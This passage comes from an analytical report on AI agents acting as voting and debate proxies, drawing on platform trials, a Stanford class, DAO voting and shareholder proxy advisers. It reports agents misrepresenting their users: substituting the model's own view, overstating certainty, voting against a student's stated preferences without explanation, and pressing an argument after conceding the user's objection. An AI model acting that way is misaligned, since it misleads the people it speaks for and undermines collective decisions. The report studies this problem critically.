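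Each debate produces a single consensus statement. Any agent can propose one after reading the opinions, and every agent ranks the proposals by how well they fit its user. The Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked votes, then compares the proposals two at a time. One proposal beats another if more agents rank it higher, and a proposal that beats all the others wins. If there is a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule gives priority to the clearest victories. The platform puts each new proposal in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next look at it. A mistake in an agent's memory can therefore affect its opinion, proposals and rankings in every debate it joins.

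Low and colleagues tested whether the winning statements were representative by comparing them with a simple AI summary of all the opinions. Two AI judges, a GPT model and a Claude model, read each agent's memory and opinion and chose the statement that suited the agent better. The GPT judge chose the winning statement over the summary 62% of the time, and the Claude judge did so 93% of the time. The judges disagreed about a summary written to be as specific as possible, which the GPT judge chose over the simple one 26% of the time and the Claude judge 87%. No users took part in the judging, so a statement could score well even if the agent's memory was wrong about its user.

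### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues also measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1:

| How the agent wrote the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Run by the user outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions from agents acting alone began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a memory that counted as substantial, although the threshold was only 200 characters, or about 35 words. Agents with longer memories gave, if anything, slightly more similar opinions (a correlation of 0.15), perhaps because people who tell their agents a lot are a narrower group.

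The researchers suspect that the model's view of a topic is replacing the user's. Opinions from agents outside the platform were just as similar, and the researchers presume that those agents ran on a wider range of models, so they conclude that language models in general converge on such topics. But the researchers don't know which models these agents used, and the agents could have read other opinions before writing their own.

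Similar wording is weak evidence of misrepresentation. Suppose all 54 agents in a debate write nearly the same opinion in favor of a rule. If 50 of the users favor the rule, the agents have misrepresented four of them, but if only 30 do, the agents have misrepresented 24. The similarity score is the same either way. Two opinions that differ only by the word "not" would also get a high similarity score, even though they are opposite votes.

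Some of the similarity comes from the instructions. Habermolt tells its agents to state a clear position in the first sentence, give the strongest reason in the second, and avoid words like "however", so the agents will sound alike even when their users disagree.

The lower score after an interview is also hard to interpret because users who send an agent to a particular debate have chosen a topic they care about, and they probably have more to say about it than the average user. The comparison is therefore between different people, possibly on different topics, with different amounts of information.

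In a stronger test, users would vote on a question before seeing anything from their agent. The agent would then vote once from memory and again after an interview, and the researchers would compare both votes with the user's. From the number of wrong votes and their direction, they could calculate the net directional error. They could also check how often each agent's vote matches a randomly chosen stranger's. If it matches the stranger's as often as its own user's, the memory is contributing nothing.

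### Thirty students and ten proposals

The Stanford class came closest to this test. Before the class met, every student voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that the answers would later be used to score an AI agent. According to Free Systems, two of the agents matched all ten votes, but the class average was 62%.

One of the perfect scores went to the student who had demanded ten hard questions on neglected topics. The other went to a student who answered only a few questions about proposals, then told Claude to ask about his broader values and challenge his answers to see whether he could defend them. Claude periodically summarized its understanding of his views, and he responded.

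Hall and his co-authors put the chance of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had guessed at random. However, the average agent did better than chance. If each of thirty agents had a 62% chance of getting any given vote right, there would be two or more perfect scores about 3% of the time. That is still unusual, but some people are easier to predict than others. For example, an agent needs very little interviewing to predict the votes of a student who supports every environmental and social proposal. Nobody assigned the interview methods at random, so we can't tell whether the methods or the students explain the two perfect scores.

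Ten votes are also too few to judge a single agent. An agent that is right 62% of the time in the long run will get five or fewer right out of ten about a third of the time. The class average is more reliable, but it comes from one group of undergraduates voting on the same ten proposals, and different proposals might have given quite a different figure.

The most useful missing comparison is with an agent that has an empty preferences file. If that agent had matched 60% of the votes, the interviews would have added almost nothing. Its votes would also have shown the model's default on each proposal, so Hall and his co-authors could have checked whether the wrong votes tended to match that default.

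### People liked their agents, but were the agents accurate?

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, mostly at Google DeepMind. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The 746 participants, recruited to resemble the US population, each divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy. For AI and the economy, the priorities were growth, protecting human jobs, taxing AI companies, and a universal basic income.

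Every participant tried three processes in random order. In the direct discussion, they debated with four AI agents that played other people, while another AI drafted the group's budget. In the process with "pluralistic agents", an agent interviewed the participant and then debated in their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget.

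Participants gave the direct discussion an average satisfaction rating of 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They generally found the agents useful. They rated the agents' process about as fair as the direct discussion, and both as fairer than the single AI.

Anthis and colleagues emphasize that the agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction lost when a single AI replaced direct discussion. That figure is for the questionnaire participants filled in after each process. Based on the published effect sizes, the share recovered was 58% in the final side-by-side comparison and only 40% in the ratings collected during the processes. The "direct" discussion also included no other humans. Participants split evenly when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among people, but none of them had tried such a discussion in the study.

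Most participants said that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't say themselves. These answers are the trial's only measure of fidelity, and they explained almost none of the preference for taking part directly. People seem to have wanted something besides accuracy. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". Participants whose agents were less cooperative, and so argued harder for them, preferred the agents over direct discussion more strongly.

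A satisfied user may therefore have an inaccurate agent. An earlier part of the study, which used AI personas instead of people, illustrates how this can happen. In 1,000 debates, groups of agents wrote rules for large teams of AI agents. The personas found the rule they wanted most in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups in which nobody had represented them. The policies were very similar, with 916 of them requiring human approval for certain actions. If most groups arrive at similar rules, people can be happy with the result even when their agent represented them inaccurately.

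Free Systems describes a similar problem in negotiations. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents for 69 employees made 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total, and the employees were generally satisfied with how their agents represented them. Other negotiation research found that people with weaker models got worse deals and often did not notice.

Anthis and colleagues could have measured fidelity more directly by asking each agent to fill in a budget from the interview alone, then comparing it with the preferred budget the participant entered before each process. This comparison would still have been imperfect, because participants' own budgets moved by 13.9 percentage points on average after the agents' debate and 15.4 after the direct discussion.

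### Long messages and stubborn agents

An agent can represent its user accurately and still have too much or too little influence on the group. Anthis and colleagues studied this in 5,947 simulated debates, in which AI personas gave their agents randomly varied instructions. They measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to the persona's own:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

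Here pᵢ is the percentage the persona wanted for priority i, and gᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. If the persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

Personas had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than giving the true ones. Agents that spoke later in each round also did better. Telling the agent to argue more analytically made no difference. Of the models from five companies, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

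The researchers then ran 6,000 more debates with only Google's Gemini models. On average, a persona's preferred budget was 75.0% similar to its own group's final budget and 68.8% similar to the budgets of groups it had not joined. Having an agent in the debate therefore raised similarity by 6.2 points. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 added about 3.4 points, and setting its cooperativeness to 1 out of 10 instead of 10 added about 3.1. The choice of Gemini model mattered less, with a difference of 1.3 points between the best and the worst.

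These effects can shift a collective decision even if no agent misreads its user. If people on one side of an issue tend to give their agents more forceful instructions, or can afford a more persuasive model, the result moves towards their position. A secret ballot with one vote per proxy avoids this, because a long argument then counts no more than a short one.

### Do users notice mistakes and fix them?

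Habermolt lets users rewrite anything their agent has said, but only eight of the 91 people who had posted an opinion through one of its own agents had ever revised one. We can't tell from this how often the agents were wrong, because we don't know how many users checked. The share of checkers who found something to fix could be about 9% if every user checked, or nearly 90% if only one in ten did.

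Low and Duys think that people don't check when nothing depends on the debate. To bring them back, the platform sends a weekly email about the action that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent the user. But the judge compares the action with the agent's memory, so it may miss a mistake that is already in the memory.

Low and colleagues recorded only 12 exchanges in which a user asked an agent to rewrite an opinion, about half of them prompted by a one-off email. These requests show some of the errors agents make. Several users wanted weaker claims, such as calling infrastructure "supporting" instead of "essential". Others wanted to add a consideration the agent had left out, and one couldn't understand the expert prose.

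The demand for weaker claims is probably connected to Habermolt's ban on hedging. If so, all of the platform's own agents may exaggerate certainty because they share the same instructions, and switching to a different base model wouldn't fix this. The exaggeration might not change a yes-or-no vote for someone with a firm opinion, but it could turn a doubtful user's abstention into a vote.

Nine of the 12 exchanges ended in a saved revision, two of them with substantial text the user had added by hand. In one of the other three, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up. A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory for future debates but leaves its opinions in earlier debates unchanged, so users have more work to do when their agents have joined more debates.

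With so few people making corrections, most of a shared error would remain. If a model creates a net directional error of ten points and a random 9% of users find and fix their agent's mistakes, the error falls only to 9.1 points.

In a second Stanford session, students noticed mistakes immediately but couldn't correct them. Their agents voted in a simulated legislature on the three most divisive proposals and could buy or sell votes for tokens. Each student watched a live log of their own agent's reasoning. One saw her agent vote against her preferences every time without giving a clear reason, and another saw hers switch sides on the proposal she cared about most.

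An agent can vote against its user's stated view and still do what the user wants. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The student said this part of the exercise best matched what he wanted. A test that only compared votes with stated views would have counted the sold vote as an error.

### Blockchain delegates that vote as a block

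AI proxies have already cast votes with some real consequences in a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, whose members vote online with digital tokens. The largest trial took place at Arbitrum, which runs a network for faster transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. According to L2BEAT, which votes on Arbitrum's decisions, the DAO lent 7 million of its tokens in September 2024 to a voting pool run by the company Event Horizon. The loan was meant to give small holders a meaningful say.

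Event Horizon at first drew only 10 to 15 voters per proposal, against a target of 2,625, according to Shreves's *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. The company then let users create AI agents, and its *The mission* reports that the number of voters rose from 10 to 150 in two weeks.

These agents come very close to the situation that worries critics of AI proxies. Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* state that all agents use the same model and the same library of documents. The agents differ only in a description of the user's personality and a list of remembered requests. They vote automatically on every new proposal unless the user steps in. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* calls the lack of differentiation between agents one of the approach's greatest limitations and says that changing the prompt makes only subtle differences.

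Even so, the agents didn't all vote the same way. On a change to Arbitrum's quorum in October 2025, chvax.eth's *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] AIP* lists 254 votes in favor, 40 against and 84 abstentions in the pool. On higher pay for an investment council, chvax.eth's *[ARBITRUM] AGV Council Compensation Calibration* lists 229 in favor, 123 against and 32 abstentions. In an election with six candidates, recorded in chvax.eth's *[ARBITRUM] AGV*, the leader got less than 40%. Agents that share a model can evidently still disagree, but without the users' own votes we can't tell whether the agents' disagreements matched those of their users.

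The pool's voting rule makes shared errors more dangerous, because the pool casts all its tokens, including the minority's, for whichever option wins among its agents. In the vote on pay, a shared error that switched 54 of the 384 votes from no to yes would have been enough to put the whole pool on the wrong side. Event Horizon has proposed splitting the tokens in proportion to the agents' votes. It also suggested that the pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a contested vote. That would limit the damage but leave users without a say in the votes where they had the most influence.

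Arbitrum's members had not approved the switch to AI agents. In May 2025, L2BEAT asked them to decide whether the pool should keep its tokens, and the most popular option cut the loan to 100,000 tokens. The discussion thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* confirms that the other 6.9 million were returned. The pool therefore had much less voting power by the October votes.

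Event Horizon has defended its approach by asking whether people would prefer ten humans voting manually or 10,000 agents with 90% accuracy. If that hypothetical 90% were true, the agents' total could be off by at most ten percentage points. Ten voters drawn at random from an evenly divided membership would typically be off by about 16 points, so the agents would do better. The agents might do worse than a hundred random voters, whose typical error is five points. At the 62% accuracy that the Stanford agents achieved, shared errors could put the total off by as much as 38 points.

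In a forum post about the switch, Event Horizon suggested asking users follow-up questions after votes and treating continued use as a sign that users feel accurately represented. Continued use is poor evidence when voting is automatic, because users who have forgotten about the agent count the same as users who are satisfied with it. The company already lets users preview their agent's vote. It could hide the preview from a random sample of users, ask them to vote first, and compare their votes with the agent's.

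## A human precedent: shareholders who follow the same voting adviser

Investment funds let outside firms fill in their ballots long before Event Horizon built its agents. At public companies' annual meetings, shareholders elect directors and vote on executives' pay and on proposals from other shareholders, like the ten in the Stanford class. According to *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds own 70% of the shares in US public companies and vote 91% of them, while individual investors vote 29% of theirs.

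A fund with shares in hundreds of companies has many proposals to vote on. The average mutual fund voted on 1,504 in 2017, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Funds and Proxy Voting*. Since 2003, US regulators have required mutual funds to vote in their clients' best interests, so a fund that doesn't vote takes a legal risk. Investors who are free to abstain often do. In *Optional Shareholder Voting*, Iliev and Lowry (2026) found that only 44% of one such group, which includes hedge funds and private wealth managers, vote on executive pay.

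Many funds therefore buy advice, nearly always from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis. The industry calls these firms proxy advisers because in company law a proxy is anyone authorized to vote a shareholder's shares. In 2021, ISS had 48% of the market and Glass Lewis 42%, measured by the assets of the funds they advised (Shu 2024, *The proxy advisory industry*).

The advisers also run the software that funds vote with. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) studied 25,046 funds that used Glass Lewis's platform between 2011 and 2017. The platform fills in each ballot with the recommendations the fund has subscribed to. At most funds, it submits the ballot four days before the meeting unless someone has already voted by hand. The average fund voted by hand on only 36% of its ballots.

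### How many votes an adviser moves

Companies that ISS opposes get less support from shareholders, but this alone doesn't prove that ISS influences votes. A pay package bad enough for ISS to oppose might have lost shareholders' support anyway.

Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, avoided this problem by using a rule that ISS followed in 2010 and 2011. As Malenko explains, ISS first checked a company's shareholder returns over one and three years, and examined executive pay in depth only if those returns were below the industry median. Companies just below the median are much like those just above it, but ISS opposed the pay package at 25% of companies just below and only 10% of those just above.

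If ISS had no influence, support for executive pay should have been about the same on both sides of the line. Support was lower just below it, and the size of the drop implies that a negative recommendation reduces a company's support by 25 percentage points. (The line changed the recommendation for only 15% of companies, so average support would drop by just under four points.) A 25-point reduction matters because companies tend to change their pay practices when more than 20% of votes go against them.

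The estimate applies only to pay votes in those two years at companies near the cutoff, although simpler comparisons gave similar figures for other companies and later years. It also doesn't show that the votes were mistaken. If ISS noticed bad pay packages that busy funds would have missed, its influence improved the result.

*Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2013) contains some evidence of shared mistakes. About a quarter of mutual funds voted with the voting adviser ISS on nearly everything for five years. On contentious pay votes, funds with little reason to do their own research followed ISS 86% of the time, compared with 15% for those with the most reason. The two groups disagreed most on issues where ISS opposed management at almost every company, whatever the circumstances. Funds that looked at each case often rejected this blanket rule, which resembles a base model's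 default position.

We can't be sure that the active funds were right. In an earlier version of their paper, Iliev and Lowry found that the most passive funds earned lower returns, but the difference could have been chance. The published version (Iliev and Lowry 2015) reports that active voters earned more. But a fund that researches its votes well probably researches its investments well too, so its voting may not explain the higher returns.

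Shu compared how clients and non-clients of each adviser voted on the same proposals. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to do the same. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points. The voting software also seems to matter. Among investors who bought advice from both firms, those using ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those using Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. This may be partly because it is easy to accept a ballot that someone else has already filled in, but some funds may also have chosen the platform of the adviser they trusted more.

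Fully automatic voting is common among funds but rarely decides an election. In *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), John Matsusaka and Chong Shu call a fund family (all of one company's funds) a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes match the recommendations of its adviser or of management. In 2021, a third of fund families were robo-voters, most of them following ISS. But they were mostly small and cast only about 2% of all votes. Their share of the vote exceeded the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections.

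A group with 2% of the votes can't produce a 25-point swing. The two findings are compatible because the 2% excludes pension funds and any fund that follows its adviser on most questions but decides a few itself. Funds that decide a few questions themselves fail the 99% test, but ISS can still change many of their votes.

### Do the advisers follow their clients?

Defenders of the advisers reply that funds agree with the advice because they helped to shape it. This could explain part of Shu's 20 points, since a fund may choose an adviser whose views it shares. It can't easily explain Malenko and Shen's result, because clients' opinions don't change abruptly at the industry's median return.

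The reply is stronger for custom advice. Hu and colleagues found that about 80% of funds received recommendations that Glass Lewis had based on a custom policy, nearly always the client's own. Among ballots that were apparently submitted automatically, 95% of those from funds without a custom policy matched Glass Lewis's standard advice on every item. For funds with a custom policy, the figure was 75%, and only 59% at meetings with environmental or social proposals. In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that it would stop giving standard recommendations.

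So most funds don't just copy one adviser. But a custom policy is better at adapting advice to a client's values than at correcting factual mistakes. If Glass Lewis misreads a pay package, clients with quite different policies can all get bad advice about it. An AI proxy's preferences file has the same limitation, because one base model interprets the ballot for everyone.

Advisers also respond to their clients as a group. Shu found that advisers were more likely to change a recommendation after many investors had voted against it. But advice that suits the average client can still distort a vote, according to the model in *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025). Suppose investors with 60% of the shares care only about profit, while the other 40% would give up $10 a share to cut emissions. The average across all shares is $4. An adviser that caters to this average will recommend a plan that cuts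 emissions and costs $3 a share. If everyone follows the advice, the plan passes unanimously, although investors with 60% of the shares would have voted against it on their own.

### Why accurate advice can make a vote worse

Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, modeled what happens when shareholders can buy the same advice instead of doing their own research. The shareholders vote on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value, and all of them want it to rise. Each can pay for research that is right with probability p, pay for a recommendation that is right with probability a, or do neither and vote at random. Shareholders who do their own research make independent mistakes, while those who buy the recommendation all make the same mistake, like voters who copy the opinion leader in jury theory.

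A single vote matters only if the other votes are tied. Call the probability of a tie T. If nobody else is doing research, a shareholder's two options are worth

own research = (p − ½) × T

advice = (a − ½) × T

T is the same in both lines, so if the two options cost the same, the shareholder should buy the advice whenever a is greater than p, no matter how many others already follow it. But the number of followers is crucial for the group, as it was for the thousand voters who all delegated to one expert.

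Research costs money, so not everyone would do it even without an adviser. The working paper, Malenko and Malenko (2016), has an example with 35 shareholders in which research is right 65% of the time and costs each of them 1.5% of what they stand to gain from the proposal. Without an adviser, each does research with a probability of 44.5% and otherwise votes at random. From the paper's formulas, we can calculate how often the majority is then right, and how this changes when an adviser enters the market:

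| Adviser's accuracy | Majority's accuracy, adviser charges the most profitable fee | Majority's accuracy, advice is free and everyone follows it |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 79% | 79% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% | 95% |
| 100% | 84% | 100% |

An adviser that is right 75% of the time is better informed than any of the shareholders, but makes their decisions worse. An adviser that charges the most profitable fee improves the vote only if it is right more than 92% of the time. The threshold is so high because, at that fee, only about one shareholder in six buys the advice, and the others stop doing research and vote at random. If research costs half as much, more shareholders would do it if there were no adviser, so even an adviser that is never wrong makes the vote worse.

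AI proxies are cheap, so the last column is probably the better guide to them. In that column, the adviser only has to beat the 79% that shareholders managed on their own. Advice that is better than chance also helps voters who wouldn't have done any research, which may include many people by the time they reach the bottom of a long ballot.

Cheaper advice isn't always an improvement in this model. If the adviser is mediocre and some shareholders still do their own research, more of them stop when the fee falls. The model also assumes that the adviser is unbiased, which may be optimistic. Malenko, Malenko and Spatt argue in *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* that an adviser who sells research reports can profit by recommending against the more likely option, because this makes the vote look more controversial.

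### From ISS to Proxy IQ

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm became the first large manager to replace ISS and Glass Lewis with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, for its US votes. Fortune (2026) reports that the arm manages more than $7 trillion, while the law firm Paul Weiss puts the figure at about $4 trillion.

Accounts differ on how much the AI decides. Private Banker International, citing an internal memo first reported by *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that Proxy IQ analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. Paul Weiss writes that JPMorgan will rely on AI tools to make voting decisions. The switch may also be less abrupt than it sounds, since JPMorgan had already planned to remove outside recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive.

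JPMorgan intended to use Proxy IQ from the 2026 voting season, according to Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026). Little else about it appears to be public as of late 2026. Its base model, the principles it follows, and how often portfolio managers overrule it are all unknown.

Proxy IQ could make shareholders' errors less correlated, because one very large investor no longer shares an adviser with the rest. But the errors would become more correlated again if other managers built similar systems on the same few base models. Andrew Hall, writing for Free Systems, imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of these votes.

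A manager that leaves ISS might still keep ISS's opinions. Hall's own shareholder adviser imitated ISS and agreed with it 90% of the time, though that figure probably overstates how well it would match ISS in general. Hall reached it with "the right prompt", and if he found that prompt by trying several on the same 35 proposals, it would do less well on new ones. He also doesn't say how well a model would have scored by giving the same answer every time. The agreement also depended on how he worded the instructions, so whoever writes Proxy IQ's instructions has some of the power that ISS used to have. Whoever writes a proposal has some too, because its wording can sway every proxy on the same model at once.

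None of this gives a say to the people whose money the funds invest. Some managers now let them choose from a menu of ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI representative instead. The fund would estimate its investors' support for a proposal as

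support = Σ vᵢqᵢ

where vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund's money and qᵢ is the model's estimate of the probability that this investor would vote yes. The fund could then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all for the majority's side.

In the simplest version, one model makes the estimate for every investor, and only the personal information differs. If the model overestimates everyone's support by five points, it estimates 53% support when the true figure is 48%. A fund that splits its votes in proportion to the estimate casts 53% of them in favor, while a fund that votts with the estimated majority casts all its votes for a proposal that most of its investors oppose, as Event Horizon's pool could.

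Nobody has yet tried this with real investors. Fulay and colleagues suggest first checking the model's predictions against investors' own votes on existing proposals. They also hope the representatives will eventually predict how investors would vote with more time and knowledge. Those predictions would be harder to check against what investors actually say.

### Shareholders and citizens

Citizens, like shareholders, have little reason to study the ballot, because a single vote almost never decides the result. *Proxy Advisory Firms' Conflicts of Interest* makes this comparison and notes that both groups rely on shortcuts. In both cases, a few suppliers could serve most of the voters. If professional investors tend to accept a pre-filled ballot, busy citizens probably will too.

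The comparison is weakest on voting power. A third of fund families are robo-voters, which follow an adviser blindly, but they cast only about 2% of the votes because large investors have more votes and more reason to do research. If a third of citizens followed their AI proxies as closely, they would cast a third of the votes. Most company votes are also one-sided, so a shared error of a few points is less likely to change the result than in a close election.

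Shareholders agree more than citizens do about what they want. Most want the company to be worth more, so an adviser's recommendations can be judged right or wrong against that goal. Citizens often disagree about the goal itself, so an adviser with perfect information could still misrepresent half of them.

AI proxies have an advantage over standard ISS advice in that a base model can give different users different answers, while ISS gives every client the same advice. Funds with custom policies already get something similar, but they employ professionals to write those policies. A citizen's proxy may have only a few casual chats to work from.

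It would also be harder to find out how closely citizens follow their proxies, because a secret ballot leaves no record of how each person voted. US mutual funds have to publish their votes, and Shu could even tell from the formatting of the forms which adviser a fund used.

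## Ways to reduce shared error and what tests show

Even with a secret ballot, a proxy service can ask a random sample of its users how they would have voted. Their answers give an estimate of the net directional error, which officials could subtract from the result. Other proposals change the mix of models, the counting rule or the user's role in the vote. Several of these have not been tested empirically.

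### Asking a random sample of users

In the earlier example, 52% of a million voters want A, but all of them delegate and only 48.7% of the proxies vote for A. The service picks 2,000 users and asks each for their own vote before they see what their proxy chose. On average, 104 of them (5.2%) want A but have a proxy that voted for B, and 38 (1.9%) want B but have a proxy that voted for A. The net error is 3.3 points towards B, and adding this to A's 48.7% gives 52.0%.

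The standard error of this corrected share is

√[(w − e²) / n]

where w is the share of wrong votes (0.071), e is the net error (0.033) and n is the number of users asked. It comes to 0.59 percentage points. A direct poll of 2,000 people that ignored the proxies would have a standard error of 1.12 points, and it would need about 7,100 people to match the audit. The audit's 95% range for A's support runs from 50.8% to 53.2%, so A has very probably won. The poll's range runs from 49.8% to 54.2%, which leaves the winner in doubt.

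The audit is more precise because it only has to estimate the proxies' mistakes, and most proxies made none. But it corrects only the total, not individual users' wrong votes.

The sample is random only if the people in it reply, and someone who delegated for lack of time may ignore a survey for the same reason. Suppose half the sample replies, and the net error is 2 points among those who reply and 4 points among those who don't. The audit then finds 2 points when the true figure is 3, and asking more people doesn't close that gap. Hasty replies are also a problem. Giving people time and arguments on both sides can help, but it raises the cost per person.

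Correcting the result with an audit also creates a political problem, because each audited answer in this example moves the corrected share by 0.05 points, the same as 500 ordinary votes. Officials might find it easier to defend using the audit only to measure the error, and holding an ordinary vote whenever that error is larger than the winner's lead.

No election has tried any of this. Researchers have tested the same kind of correction on digital twins, though, with discouraging results.

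### When the correction saves nothing

The corrected share can also be written as

sample's own support for A + λ × (all proxies' support for A − sampled users' proxies' support for A)

Setting λ = 1 gives the audit described above, and λ = 0 gives a direct poll. Statisticians can choose the value in between that makes the estimate most precise. If there are many more proxies than sampled users, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the proxies' votes and their users' votes. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but one of 0.2 removes only 4%.

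| Proxies' accuracy | Correlation between proxies' and users' votes | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.86 | 0.59 points | 0.57 points |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.00 points | 0.89 points |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.12 points | 0.97 points |
| 62% | 0.24 | 1.38 points | 1.09 points |

(All rows assume 2,000 sampled users, an evenly divided vote and equal error rates on both sides. A direct poll has a standard error of 1.12 points.)

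At 75% accuracy, the full correction is no more precise than a poll, and at 62%, the accuracy of the Stanford agents, it is less precise. When a proxy's vote is nearly unrelated to its user's, subtracting one from the other adds the proxy's randomness to the person's. A smaller λ avoids this loss of precision, but only by giving the proxies' votes little weight.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, looked for useful correlations in 12 behavioral experiments. Their twins came from a data set of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. In one experiment, people faced the same choice described as either a gain or a loss. The wording changed the twins' answers about as much as people's (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but the correlation between individual twins and their human counterparts was 0.003, so the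 twins contained almost no information about who differed from the average.

Across the 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. The researchers also tested whether the twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. This would require a correlation of at least 0.316, and the correlation never reached that level in 500 simulated repetitions of each experiment at its real size.

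Many of those experiments had little to do with anything in the twins' records, so Wang and colleagues added a more favorable test on how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, where a person's party obviously matters. Among six models, including GPT-5.4, the best possible reduction in variance was 6.9%. For a sample of 2,000, that has the same effect as adding about 150 people.

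Even this figure was calculated as if the researchers already knew the best λ. When they estimated it from 115 people's answers, the same model made the variance 17.5% larger than with no twins, partly because they measured the twins' errors in one survey and applied the correction to the respondents of another. An election audit would mostly avoid that problem because it would draw its sample from the same users whose results it corrects, but it would still gain little from weak proxies.

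With 500 human answers to correct for bias, the average gap between GPT-4.1-mini's estimates and the original survey's results fell from 46.6 points to 3.5. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap stayed near 29 points no matter how many answers the researchers used, because the model's predictions for the two sets of respondents differed so much. A correction measured on one group of voters may therefore fail for another.

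An audit can work with poor proxies, but it then costs as much as a good poll and the proxies contribute nothing. Better proxies make it much cheaper. Claude matched about 85% of the respondents' reported presidential votes for 2020, which in an evenly divided electorate would cut the variance of the audit's estimate roughly in half. The personas did no better than guessing on the 33 local projects in Aarau, so they would not reduce the variance there.

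### Spreading users over several models

A proxy service could assign its users at random to several base models. Suppose each model's net directional error on a ballot question is typically 3 points (its standard deviation), with no constant lean in either direction, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of c. With k models and equal numbers of users, the typical error of the total is

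3 × √{[1 + (k − 1)c] / k}

| Number of models | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The last column is probably the most realistic. Li and Hai measured latent correlations of about 0.6 between models from different families, and six models shared about 58% of the variance in their errors on Zerhoudi's poll questions. Neither figure describes biases on real ballot questions, which nobody has measured.

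If A has 52% support and the errors follow a bell curve, B wins about 25% of the time with a single model. Using three models whose errors have a correlation of c = 0.6 lowers this to 22%, and using an unlimited number of such models lowers it to 19%. If the three models' errors were uncorrelated, B would win 12% of the time.

Adding a less accurate model can increase the overall error. Suppose one model is typically off by 3 points and another by 5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Dividing users equally between them raises the typical error from 3 points to 3.6, and the error is lowest when no users are assigned to the second model. The second model would help only if it were more accurate or its errors were less correlated with the first model's.

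Random assignment, unlike free choice, gives each model a comparable set of users, so if one model's total is 48% for A and another's is 53%, at least one of them must be biased. With hundreds of thousands of users per model, even a gap of half a point would be unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the totals can't reveal an error that all the models share, and random assignment means that two people with the same views may get different votes by chance. No one appears to have tried random assignment with voters.

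### Requiring more votes for approval

Li and Hai tested whether a committee of models does better with a threshold other than a simple majority. They measured each committee's error rates and correlations on half of their benchmark items, used these measurements to choose how many approvals to require, and checked the result on the other half. A committee's loss was the share of good items it rejected plus κ times the share of bad items it approved, where κ reflects how common and how harmful bad approvals are. When κ is high, the committee should require more approvals.

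Simple majorities had an average loss of 60.3, on a scale where rejecting every good item and approving no bad ones scores 100. Choosing the threshold to suit κ, while assuming that the models' errors were independent, lowered the loss to 52.5. Using the measured correlations lowered it to 50.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the two kinds of mistake differently. Accounting for correlations changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases but contributed less than a fifth of the improvement.

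These committees had between three and nine votes and judged items with known answers. A ballot question about preferences has no answer key for judging which approvals are good or bad. If officials suspected a lean of up to 3 points towards "yes", they could require 53% for approval. But if there were no lean, that threshold would block proposals that 51% or 52% of voters want. Officials would also need new measurements whenever the base model changed.

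### Giving less weight to votes that move together

A more radical proposal would count similar voters for less. It grew out of quadratic funding, a way of topping up donations from a central pool. If person i gives cᵢ to a project, the project is due

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

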